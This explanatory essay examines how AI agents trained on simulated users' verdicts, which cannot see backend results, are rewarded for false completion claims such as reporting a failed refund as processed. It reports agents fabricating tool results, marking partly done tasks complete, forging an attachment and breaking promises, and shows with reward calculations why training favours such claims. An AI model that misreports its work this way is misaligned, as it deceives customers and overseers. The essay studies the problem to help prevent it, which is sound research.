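# Simulated users judging task success from agent claims they cannot verify

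## What a simulated user sees, and how its verdict becomes a reward

Companies increasingly use AI agents to handle refunds, bookings and account changes. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools and writing messages to a user. Developers can't rehearse with real customers thousands of times, so they often train and test agents with a simulated user, a second language model prompted to play the customer. The agent's actions take effect, or fail to, in the backend, the databases and services behind the conversation, which the simulated user usually can't see. When developers ask the simulated user whether the agent succeeded, it has to rely on the agent's messages, but they can still use its answer as a reward when training the agent.

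For example, a simulated user might ask a shop's agent for a $120 refund. The agent calls the refund tool, which returns an error, and no money moves. The agent then writes, "Your refund is processed." A customer whose refund had gone through would read the same message, so the simulated user may well thank the agent, end the conversation and, if asked, give a good rating.

The agent's last message is a completion claim, in which the agent says it has done what the user asked. The simulated user's verdict is its judgment of whether the agent succeeded, which can be a rating, a yes or no, or a signal that ends the conversation. A false acceptance is a verdict of success on a task the agent did not accomplish. A state check is a program that compares the backend at the end of the episode with the state the task required.

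| What happens | Agent | Simulated user | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for $120 back | sees it | wrote it | does not read it |
| Agent calls the refund tool | sees it | does not see it | sees only lasting effects |
| Tool returns an error | sees it | does not see it | does not read it |
| Agent writes that the refund is processed | wrote it | sees it | does not read it |
| Backend holds no refund at the end | can infer it from the error | does not see it | sees it |

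The observation gap is the difference between what happened in the backend and what the simulated user can see of it. In this episode, the simulated user can't see the error message or that the database entry is missing. The agent can see the error, which is in its own record of the conversation. A state check that reads only the database will detect the missing refund, but not that the agent told the customer otherwise.

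### How developers build a simulated user

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that much later work builds on. Its simulated user is a language model (originally GPT-4) with a private instruction as its system prompt. The instruction gives the model an identity, a goal, some preferences and often a mood. In one example, the user is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief, and who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. On each turn, the model writes a reply based on its instruction and the dialogue so far. It cannot see the agent's tool calls or their results. When it writes a stop marker, the episode ends and scoring begins.

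A fuller specification comes from Thinkingbox, a sandbox with 507 business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe. Their simulated user has no tools, no access to the backend and no view of the checks that decide the score. The opening request is a fixed text. For every later turn the model receives three things:

- the transcript, filtered down to the messages that a user would see, without tool calls, tool results or the agent's reasoning;
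- a block of private context, holding behavioral rules and the facts the user may disclose if asked;
- the agent's latest message, repeated separately as the one to answer.

The system prompt consists mostly of restrictions. The simulated user must not invent facts, must copy names, dates and numbers word for word, must answer only what the agent asked, must say "I don't know" when it has no answer, and must refuse to do the agent's work. Under the rule most relevant to the refund, the simulated user should reply "Thanks, that solves it" if the agent's last message resolves the need and asks nothing.

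Another line offers limited protection against a false report. It tells the model to treat the agent's latest message as instructions and questions only, "not a factual source", but the prompt also lets the model use facts from the conversation history, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, includes that same message. More importantly, the private context includes the customer's wish for $120 but not whether the money arrived. A simulated user that followed the prompt exactly would have a thank-you line ready to send and no fact to check the agent's claim against.

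Designs also differ in who can end the conversation. In Thinkingbox the agent ends it, and if it doesn't, the run stops after at most ten follow-up turns from the user. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a part in the decision. The benchmark tests whether agents can replan when, for instance, a ticket price changes halfway through a purchase, and its user prompt contains the rule "If the task is fully satisfied, reply with the completion signal exactly". The simulated user sees only a user profile and the agent's messages, so it has to judge the whole task without being able to check the result.

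These simulated users are also easy customers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, observe that in both training and evaluation the simulated user is almost always cooperative and fully informative. Li and colleagues say the same of theirs, and add that it never misremembers, changes its goal or turns uncooperative after repeated failures. Nor can it do what a real customer might do about a missing $120, which is to open a banking app and look. (Some designs do hand the user tools: τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has what the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a dual-control environment.)

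### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The agent attempts a task, something assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Many of the systems below use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives credit according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

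advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries the refund task eight times, and two attempts earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each attempt that earned 1 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each that earned 0 gets about −0.58. Bao and colleagues point out that standard GRPO gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit. If the episode with the failed refund is one of the two that earned 1, training reinforces the sentence "Your refund is processed" as strongly as the polite greeting and the tool call.

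The formula is the same no matter who or what assigned the 1. The designer makes that choice, and published systems have made it in at least four ways.

τ-bench's reward is the product of two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final state of the database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the sums Mei Davis wanted to know. If a refund task required the figure 120 in the messages, the false report would pass that part, but the database score would be 0, and so would the reward. Yao and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for real success, since an agent could issue a return without asking for the confirmation that policy requires.

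Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used τ-bench for training. They describe their work as the first in agentic tool use to include simulated users in the reinforcement learning loop. GPT-4o played the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, and the agent received a reward of 1 for fully resolving the task and 0 otherwise. They dropped τ-bench's requirement about the content of messages because they found it interfered with learning correct tool use. The agent's final claims to the customer therefore don't directly affect its reward, whether they are true or false.

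Thinkingbox also trains agents on its state checks and requires every check to pass. Thirty of its tasks also test the final message, which can include checking whether the message is consistent with what the agent did. STT-Arena gives partial credit on tasks that have a solution. The reward is the share of check functions that the final state satisfies, so meeting three out of four conditions earns 0.75. The user's completion signal does not affect this reward.

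**Another language model can read the full record**, including tool calls and errors, and score the episode. STT-Arena does this for tasks that are impossible by design, where the agent should recognize the obstacle and tell the user. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) break the judgment into small yes-or-no questions, each tied to evidence at a particular step, because they consider such questions more stable than an overall grade. Their user turns come from recorded conversations, not a live simulated user. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a single model with 8 billion parameters to invent the task, play the user and the tools, and verify the result with a reward of 1, 0 or −1. The simulated user can end the conversation with an empty reply, but the reward comes from the verifier. Any of these judges would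 be shown the refund tool's error but might still overlook it.

**A state that a language model infers.** *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) describes a way to score final states without building a real database. In this method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, one language model simulates the tools and another, the state tracker, reads the full interaction and infers what the database would now contain. An action such as adding money to a balance changes this proxy state only if the tool's output indicates success. A judge then compares the proxy state with the outcome the scenario requires. The refund error would leave the proxy state unchanged, so the episode would fail.

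The simulated user in this system writes a done marker when it believes the agent has met its goal. The PayPal team uses the marker to stop the conversation and fine-tunes only on episodes that the judge passes. Human experts agreed with the judges more than 90% of the time.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of a simulated user's own verdict becoming the reward. It trained a model to be a more empathetic conversation partner. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every message from the model, the simulated user reasons about how the message made it feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. Training raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user.

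Wang and colleagues call the rewards in RLVER verifiable, meaning that each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the persona and the dialogue. That reasoning uses no outside facts. This is less of a defect here than it would be in judging whether a refund was issued, because the designers want to change the simulated user's mood, and there is no outside record of that mood for the user to get wrong.

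*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of eight training environments that do not all compute reward the same way. The customer-service environment follows τ-bench and scores task completion. Another environment rewards the agent for asking questions that uncover what a vague user wants. In that environment, one model call writes the user's reply without access to the list of missing details, and a second call, which has the list, scores the question. In the persuasion environment, a single call does both. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, reads the agent's argument, answers it and states its new position on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of steps it moved toward disagreement, divided by six. Qian and colleagues explain that persuasion has no verifiable answer, so they define success as a change in the user's attitude.

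### Why designers fall back on the verdict

A state check requires someone to write and maintain the database, the tools that read and change it, and the assertions about how it should look afterwards. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, an earlier benchmark built around app interfaces, which reports about 60,000 lines of code for its engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months. Zhang and colleagues wanted their agent to practice with 5,000 tools, which was too many to build as working services.

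The usual shortcut is to have a language model simulate the tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) does this and also has the simulator compute the reward, to avoid building a separate environment for each task. But a simulated refund tool keeps no record of the refunds it issues. *EnvScaler* (2026) argues that such environments are prone to hallucination and inconsistency and lack persistent state management, and proposes automatically generating real programs instead. Tang and colleagues reply, in effect, that generating these programs requires a complex pipeline and expensive proprietary models.

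A designer without a working backend has to get the reward from a language model's assessment of the episode. Adding a judge or a state tracker requires more model calls and more prompts to write and validate. The simulated user is already running and has the customer's goal and the conversation in its context, so one more line in its prompt will make it output a score.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case so far for this option in general chat assistants. Naous and colleagues trained simulated users on real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had the simulated users write a hidden assessment before each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The assessment is hidden because people seldom voice theirs. In the labeled training data, about 14% of user turns criticized the assistant and only 1.3% praised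 it. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were competitive with those trained on an outside judge's scores, and using the ratings cut the computation by more than half. Naous and colleagues also argue for using the simulated user's ratings because an outside judge may be a poor guide to what the user thinks.

They restricted the hidden reasoning to what a user can observe, such as formatting or whether the assistant followed every part of an instruction, and excluded judgments that users could not realistically make. This is sound for simulating satisfaction, since a real customer would be pleased to read that the refund is processed, at least until a bank statement showed no refund. But the more accurately such a simulated user imitates a person at the moment of reading, the more faithfully it reproduces the observation gap.

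A simulated user can take part in an episode without supplying the reward, as in τ-bench, MUA-RL and Thinkingbox. In those systems, the refund episode could end with a satisfied customer and a reward of 0, because the customer's false acceptance wouldn't affect the reward. The problem arises when the simulated user's verdict sets the reward, because the same episode then earns a 1.

The systems above that use the verdict as the reward train empathy, persuasion and general chat, while those built around refunds and bookings get their reward from other sources. Using the verdict to reward agents that handle refunds and bookings would be dangerous, and it would take only a small change to existing designs. In PayPal's setup, the simulated user already announces when it considers its goal met, and a developer who wanted to avoid running the state tracker and the judge could count that announcement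 as success.

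## What counts as a false completion claim

When the failed refund earns a reward of 1, the agent has written something false and the simulated user has accepted an unfinished task, but either error can occur without the other.

For an episode as a whole, judged success means that the simulated user's verdict was positive, and actual success means that the agent accomplished what the user asked for. A designer who collects ratings has to pick a cut-off for a positive verdict. Both measures are then yes or no, so there are four combinations.

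| Judged success | Actual success | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The $120 goes back, the agent says so, and the customer is pleased |
| Yes | No | The refund tool returns an error, the agent writes that the refund is processed, and the customer thanks it |
| No | Yes | The $120 goes back, but the agent never mentions it, and the customer leaves thinking nothing happened |
| No | No | The refund tool returns an error, the agent says so, and the customer gives a poor rating |

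False acceptance is the combination in the second row. An honest failure report will usually land in the last one.

Simulated users can give low ratings to successful runs and high ratings to failed ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with different personas asked agents to carry out tasks on websites. Of the 646 persona runs that met every requirement, 25.9% received a satisfaction rating of 3 or lower out of 5. A dissatisfied user may still believe the task was done, so these ratings are not all wrong verdicts. In another run, the agent stopped before sending a job offer to a freelancer. The run failed the automatic check, but the user rated it 5 out of 5.

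The user had asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything, so the agent was right to stop and this was not a false acceptance. Stops that the user had requested accounted for 11.2% of the runs that lost points. Actual success therefore has to mean doing what this user asked for, and a state check written for a slightly different request can misjudge it.

A false acceptance doesn't require a false claim. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user whose task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user asked only for the phone number, said thanks and rated the call a success. The task was incomplete, but the system had said nothing false. Conversely, if an agent says "Your refund is processed" when it isn't, the claim is false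 even if a suspicious customer doesn't believe it.

### The definition and its neighbors

An agent's completion claim, stated or implied, counts as false if the backend or the agent's own tool record contradicts it. In the refund example, both do.

Researchers differ over whether to check a completion claim against the agent's context or the final state of the environment. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, say an agent overclaims if its final response reports an action, or a degree of completion, that its context contradicts. They contrast this with the "false success" studied by Advani, where the final state of the environment contradicts the claim.

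The two tests give different results for **an honest mistake**. Suppose the refund tool returns "success" but the payment service drops the request. The agent's confirmation is false and the customer still hasn't received the $120, so it counts as a false completion claim under the definition used here. But nothing the agent had read contradicted it, so Smyth and colleagues would not call it an overclaim, and a study of agents' honesty should count such cases separately. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the result of code run in one turn as known to the agent only from the next turn. An agent that announces a refund in the same turn as it calls the tool can't yet have seen an error, although it has no grounds for the announcement.

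An agent that says "I'll refund your $120 now" and then does nothing has broken a promise, but it has not claimed completion. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) put both broken promises and false completion claims under "execution consistency", which requires an agent's claims to match its actions. They found that GPT-5 repeatedly committed to an action after the customer confirmed it and then never called the tool. Their category also includes accidents. In one run, the simulated user confirmed a $186 booking and put its stop marker in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to make the booking and never claimed to have made it.

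Cases where an agent doesn't mention a failure are harder to classify, because a message can imply completion without stating it. In one AgentDecept run on Spotify, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user wanted but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the user's to-do item complete and reported only the additions. This is a false completion claim because marking the whole item complete implied that the removals were done. If the agent had only listed the additions, it would have omitted a failure without claiming to have finished.

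Cao and colleagues call it a **corrupt success** when an agent reaches the correct end state through procedural violations. They had GPT-5 check each episode that τ-bench scored as a success for whether the agent obeyed policy, stated policy correctly, matched its claims to its actions, reported data correctly, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. They counted a success as corrupt if it had at least one violation.

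In one such episode, the agent moved a customer to the right flights and earned full reward. It had also told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., and when the tool rejected the customer's chosen refund method, it put the money on a gift card without asking. "I've changed your flight" was still true. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain, and the researchers read all 131 airline cases and confirmed at least 93.8% of them for each model. Mismatches between claims and actions, a category that also includes broken promises, made up only 2.2% to 18.9% of the violations in the airline cases, so the corruption figures don't measure how often agents make false completion claims.

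**Sycophancy** means echoing a view that the user has expressed. Cao and colleagues describe a customer who falsely said she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but still repeated her claim in its summary for a human colleague. That falsehood was about her status, not about work the agent had done. In the refund example, the customer has expressed a wish, and "Your refund is processed" gives her good news without repeating anything she believes.

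Hallucination overlaps with false completion claims. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that work on text generation uses the word for text that conflicts with facts about the world or departs from the user's input. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaims from hallucination in this sense, because they compare an overclaim with the agent's own tool record. But Lin and colleagues extend the term to fictitious or erroneous operations by agents, which would cover many false completion claims. In an AgentDecept task about returning an Amazon purchase, the model GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote out what looked like tool results, including return identifiers, and reported success. The real calls had produced errors and no returns. It seems right to call this both a hallucination and a false completion claim, though only "hallucination" suggests how the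 falsehood arose.

### Why intent can stay out of it

Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks coding agents to review a set of files and report back. A program uses the tool calls to list the files each agent touched, counting a file if the agent saw even one line unique to it. A language model judge then compares that list with the agent's report. If the agent missed some files, the judge labels the report an admission if the agent discloses the gap, an overclaim if it explicitly claims a full reading, and an omission if it does neither.

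A claim can be labelled false without knowing why the agent made it. If the record shows that the agent never opened a file and the agent reports reading it, the report is false whether the agent lost track, guessed or set out to mislead. The quality of the work doesn't matter either, since an agent could find every defect and still overclaim about how much it read. Because the label covers both carelessness and deceit, a count of overclaims is not a count of lies. This matters little for a study of rewards, because a simulated user who believes the message will give it the same score whatever the agent's reason for writing it.

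AgentDecept uses the stronger word "deception", but its auditor, also a language model, likewise judges observable reporting and makes no finding about subjective intent. It sorts misleading reports into three types:

- Falsification is an explicit false claim about a fact, action or result that the execution record contradicts. "Your refund is processed", written after the error, is one.
- Concealment is leaving out a material fact that the agent already knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed it. An agent might confirm the refund for a lamp and not mention that the shipping refund, which the customer also requested, had failed.
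- Equivocation is evasive or downplaying wording about a problem the agent had already observed, such as "Refunds can take a little while to show up" after the tool has returned an error.

A failed task that the agent reports faithfully is not deception. Most falsifications about requested work are false completion claims. An equivocal message may not be one, because a statement like "Refunds can take a little while" can be literally true. To identify concealment or equivocation, the auditor has to establish what the agent knew, which in practice means finding the problem in something the agent read before writing the report.

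### Hard cases

If an agent says "I have submitted your refund request" but only logged a note, whether the claim is false depends on how the company handles refunds. If staff read such notes and issue refunds from them, the claim is true, although the customer doesn't yet have a refund. If the company has a refund-request tool and the agent never called it, the claim is false. A customer reading only the messages could notice that "submitted" is weaker than "refunded" and ask for a reference number, but she couldn't tell where the request went, and the number might be invented, as the return identifiers were in the Amazon case.

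State checks may also fail to distinguish the requested action from one that only resembles it. In another AgentDecept task, the user wanted a return-label email forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another created its own text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported sending the printable label. The second agent got the higher task-completion score.

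Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a lamp, a chair and a rug, and the agent cancels only the lamp and the chair but writes "all done". The claim is false because "all" includes the rug, even if a designer who gives partial credit might still award two-thirds of the reward. If the agent had written "I've cancelled the lamp and the chair", a simulated user that reads carefully could compare that list with its request and ask about the rug. It couldn't tell that "all done" is false, because that message doesn't list any items to compare.

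Suppose a customer with two bookings asks to move her Boston flight to Friday, and the agent moves her Denver flight instead. If it writes "I've moved your Denver flight to Friday", the claim is true even though the task has failed, and the customer can see the mistake. If it writes "I've moved your flight to Friday", she will take this to mean the Boston flight, so the message implies something false and she has no way to know. The agent may well have made an honest mistake, but the tool record would show which booking it changed.

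A state check that looks only at the Boston booking will fail the episode. If the agent then moves that booking too, the same check will pass the episode despite the damage to the Denver booking. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) addresses this by comparing the whole backend before and after the episode. The agent fails if there is any change that the task's requirements don't account for, except in explicitly ignored fields such as timestamps.

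An agent that sends a refund and writes "I've issued your refund" has not made a false completion claim if the refund bounces three days later, because the statement was true when the agent wrote it. Neither the customer nor the agent could have known that the refund would bounce, and a state check at the end of the conversation could not have detected it. If the agent had written "The money is in your account", it would have gone beyond its evidence, even though nothing in its record contradicted the claim at the time. Whether the task succeeded depends on whether the customer asked for the refund to be sent or for the money to reach their account, and most task specifications probably don't make this clear.

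### Perceived and objective success in spoken dialogue research

Researchers who built telephone systems for looking up trains and restaurants were separating users' judgments from outcomes long before language models played the customer. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed a way to evaluate such systems. They described each task as a list of facts to exchange, such as departure city, arrival city and departure time. Task success was the agreement between the correct list and what the system and user had actually communicated, corrected for chance:

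κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. In the worked example, which uses hypothetical data, one system agreed with the correct lists 79.5% of the time when chance would give 7.9%, so κ was about 0.78. A separate survey measured user satisfaction, which determined how much weight to give task success relative to penalties such as the number of repairs in a conversation. The system with lower average task success (0.66 against 0.83) had higher average satisfaction (3.5 against 2), and its conversations were shorter and needed fewer repairs.

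With a real train-timetable system, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that speech recognition quality contributed most to user satisfaction, ahead of task success. In later work on an email system, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker used perceived task success instead of κ because it had predicted users' satisfaction better. That was reasonable for predicting satisfaction, but it replaced the outcome with the user's belief about it. Training a system on the outcome doesn't necessarily please users. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) improved objective task completion by optimizing a system for it, but found no statistically significant change in users' subjective ratings.

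A group at Cambridge then used human verdicts directly as rewards. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues had 252 paid users call a system that recommended restaurants and pubs. After each call the user pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure. A success earned 20 points, less one for each turn of the conversation. The team also checked whether the system had given all the information in the assigned task, which allowed them to measure how often users approved of incomplete calls:

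| System | Users who rated an incomplete task a success |
|---|---|
| Acting at random | 26% |
| Learning from users' ratings | 57% |
| Already trained on a simulated user | 68% |

Gašić and colleagues suggest that users easily recognize failure when a system behaves irrationally, but lean towards "success" once it behaves sensibly. If so, false acceptance becomes more common as agents become more fluent. The evidence is modest, since the random system handled only 114 calls and the objective check was imperfect (users sometimes forgot to ask for things). But ratings and objective success also diverged during training, from around the 1,500th call. When the team retrained the system on only the 1,362 of 1,952 calls where the two agreed, it clearly outperformed a version trained on all of them.

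*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013) used this filter during live training. Of 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed, and learning was smooth. The resulting system succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, compared with 93.5% for the better of two systems trained on a simulated user.

The filter works only if someone knows what the caller wanted, which is rare outside an experiment. It also discards good calls. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning from Real Users* that paid users strayed from their assigned task at least 20% of the time, so the objective check could record a failure when the system had provided everything the user asked for. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated calls to predict success from the course of a conversation, and used its predictions as the reward. The resulting system did at least as well as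 one trained with the filter, and needed 500 calls instead of about 850.

In the 2016 paper with the restaurant example, Su and colleagues learned the success predictor from real users' ratings as training went on. Their model allowed for errors in the ratings, and they asked users for a new rating only when the model was uncertain. Between the 500th and 850th calls, users rated 90.9% of conversations with this system successful, against 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. Both figures are user ratings, so they can't show which system completed more tasks.

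These repairs relied on the conversation to show whether the task had succeeded. The restaurant callers wanted information, and the conversation showed whether the system had given it to them, so a careful reader could judge success better than a caller who forgot to ask or wasn't paying attention. But the refund customer wants a change in a database, and even a careful reader can't tell from "Your refund is processed" whether it happened.

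## Why rewarding unchecked claims favours false ones

When the simulated user's verdict is the reward, an agent whose refund has failed will usually earn more by claiming success than by admitting the failure. The argument that training will therefore produce more false completion claims has five premises:

1. The simulated user's verdict depends only on the messages in the conversation.
2. A false completion claim can use the same words as a true one.
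3. The simulated user rates a claim of success above an honest failure report.
4. Training makes an agent more likely to do whatever earned a higher reward.
5. The agent already makes some false completion claims, so training has something to reinforce.

Premise 1 is a design choice that anyone can check by reading the simulated user's prompt, and premise 2 holds for any agent that writes its own messages. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are empirical, and each could fail for a particular simulated user, training method or agent.

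### What the simulated user can tell

A simulated user without backend access can still base its verdict on more than the messages if a designer writes the outcome into its instructions. Li and colleagues note that in Thinkingbox, the simulated user learns of a tool error only if the task context or the conversation mentions it. In STT-Arena, Hui and colleagues give such information to the judge of their impossible tasks, telling it that "this task has no compliant completion path".

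A simulated customer who knew that the shop couldn't refund the order could likewise reward an honest failure report without seeing any tool calls. But this works only if the designer knows in advance which tasks will fail. Instructions written before the episode can't cover unexpected failures during it, such as a payment service timing out.

Agents often word true and false claims differently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier to separate false completion claims from real successes in customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. On tasks it hadn't seen, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that, given one conversation of each kind, it would rank the false one as more suspicious 83% of the time.

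A simulated user might pick up the same cues, but the classifier learned them from conversations labeled with the help of the final database state, which simulated users don't see. Language model judges without that training never scored above 0.65. The cues also come from agents whose developers weren't trying to get past this classifier. If a simulated user marked down a telltale phrase, false claims without it would get more reward, and training would probably remove the phrase.

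### What a false claim earns

Suppose the refund tool works with probability p, the simulated user accepts a completion claim with probability a, and an honest failure report earns an average reward of h. The claim earns a whether or not it is true. An agent that tries the refund and then always claims success therefore earns a on average. An agent that reports honestly earns a when the tool works and h when it doesn't, which averages

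pa + (1 − p)h

The gain from lying is the difference:

a − [pa + (1 − p)h] = (1 − p)(a − h)

The following figures are invented for illustration, with p = 0.8, a = 0.95 and h = 0.10.

| Agent | Reward when the tool works | Reward when it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims success | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reports honestly | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The agent that always claims success gains 0.17 and has no reason to get better at refunds, because it earns 0.95 whatever p is. An honest agent that raised p from 0.8 to 0.9 would earn another 0.085.

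If the reward penalises effort, claiming success without acting scores even better. Designers sometimes include such a penalty. Gašić and colleagues, for example, deducted a point for each turn of a call. If using the refund tool carried a penalty of 0.05, an agent that used it and always claimed success would earn 0.90, while one that made the same claims without using it would earn 0.95.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model does better by guessing. But the grader has the answers, so a guess earns the point only if it is right. The refund agent has a stronger incentive to bluff, because it can earn the reward even when its own tool record contradicts its claim.

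This argument assumes that a is larger than h. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 survey, gives some indirect support for this. It notes that reward models inherit human annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, though a hedged answer is not the same as an admission that a refund failed. However, an honest report has some value to a customer, because she can phone the shop if she hears promptly that her refund failed, and a designer could tell the simulated user to rate such a report generously.

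Models admit uncertainty more often when training rewards it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training a question-answering model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, the model rarely declined to answer. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of the questions in one test set, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In another test set, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer false answers.

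In both cases the reward came from a check that could detect a wrong answer. A simulated user can't check whether a refund went through. If the designer raised h to 0.95, the agent would gain nothing by lying, but it would earn just as much by reporting failure on every task. If h were any higher, the agent would earn more by telling customers that successful refunds had failed.

No choice of a and h avoids both problems. For the verdict to strictly reward honesty whether or not the refund worked, two things must be true:

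- Truthfully reporting a success must earn more than reporting a failure, so a > h.
- Truthfully reporting a failure must earn more than claiming success, so h > a.

These contradict each other. The proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the messages, that the agent can send either message equally easily in either situation, and that the verdict is the whole reward. Because a and h are averages, the proof holds whether the verdict is a rating or a yes or no, and even if the simulated user is sometimes inconsistent. It also holds for longer conversations, as long as the agent can invent answers to follow-up questions as easily as it can look them up. It fails if the simulated user can check the answer to a question, because the verdict then depends on something other than the messages.

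Suppose a simulated user detects some false claims, perhaps from their wording, so that it accepts 95% of true claims but a smaller share of false ones. Honesty then earns the higher expected reward, whether the agent succeeded or failed, if h, the reward for honestly reporting failure, lies between the two acceptance rates. With h at 0.10, the simulated user would have to reject more than 90% of false claims. If it rejected only half of them, a false claim would still earn five times as much as an honest failure report. Raising h above 0.50 would then be enough to favour honesty, so a larger reward for failure reports could compensate for a simulated user that detects only some false claims.

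A similar result holds in what economists call cheap-talk games, where a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The message does not itself affect the sender's payoff. If that payoff depends only on what the receiver does, every message sent in equilibrium must earn the sender the same amount, because the sender would otherwise drop the one that earned less, as Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*. In the refund case, this means a = h.

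If a and h were equal, the agent could still be honest. Steg and colleagues show that some informative equilibria survive certain small changes that make the sender care about the state, so a little training for honesty from another source might then be enough to make the agent honest. But the receiver in these games responds as well as it can to the sender's strategy. A simulated user with a fixed prompt doesn't adjust to the agent, so nothing makes a and h equal.

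### What training does with the difference

Suppose the refund tool always fails on a given prompt. In eight attempts, the agent falsely claims success twice and honestly reports failure six times. The simulated user accepts the false claims and rejects the honest reports. As in the earlier calculation, each false claim gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each honest report about −0.58. Some implementations calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. Either way, training makes "Your refund is processed" more likely and "The refund failed" less likely.

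If a toy agent had a single adjustable number that controlled how often it lies after a failure, this one update would raise that rate from 25% to 34% with a learning rate of 1. Updates to real models are much smaller, but there are many of them.

On a prompt where the tool works, all eight attempts might truthfully claim success and earn a reward of 1. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) makes the same point about groups in which every answer is correct. The agent therefore learns nothing from the honest successes, and the entire training signal from these two prompts comes from the failed refund.

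If the simulated user accepts only 95% of claims, about a third of the groups with a working tool will contain at least one rejection. Training on those groups compares truthful claims with one another, so it may teach the agent how to phrase a claim but not when to make one.

Still, a verdict that is sometimes wrong doesn't always teach the wrong behavior. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO with a checker that accepts some bad answers and rejects some good ones. In their model, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

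J = (acceptance rate of good answers) − (acceptance rate of bad answers)

When J is positive, bad answers die out, and errors in checking only slow this down. When J is zero, the agent drifts, and when J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with software tests that accepted some wrong programs but still favoured correct ones on average. As the theory predicts, the wrong programs didn't become more common.

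A simulated user whose verdicts usually match the outcomes can still favour false claims over honest reports. With the invented figures, it accepts 95% of an honest agent's successes and 10% of its failures, so J is 0.85, which is high. But this J compares finished tasks with unfinished ones. After a refund has failed, the agent can either report the failure, which the simulated user accepts 10% of the time, or falsely claim success, which it accepts 95% of the time. If honest reports count as the good answers, J for this choice is −0.85.

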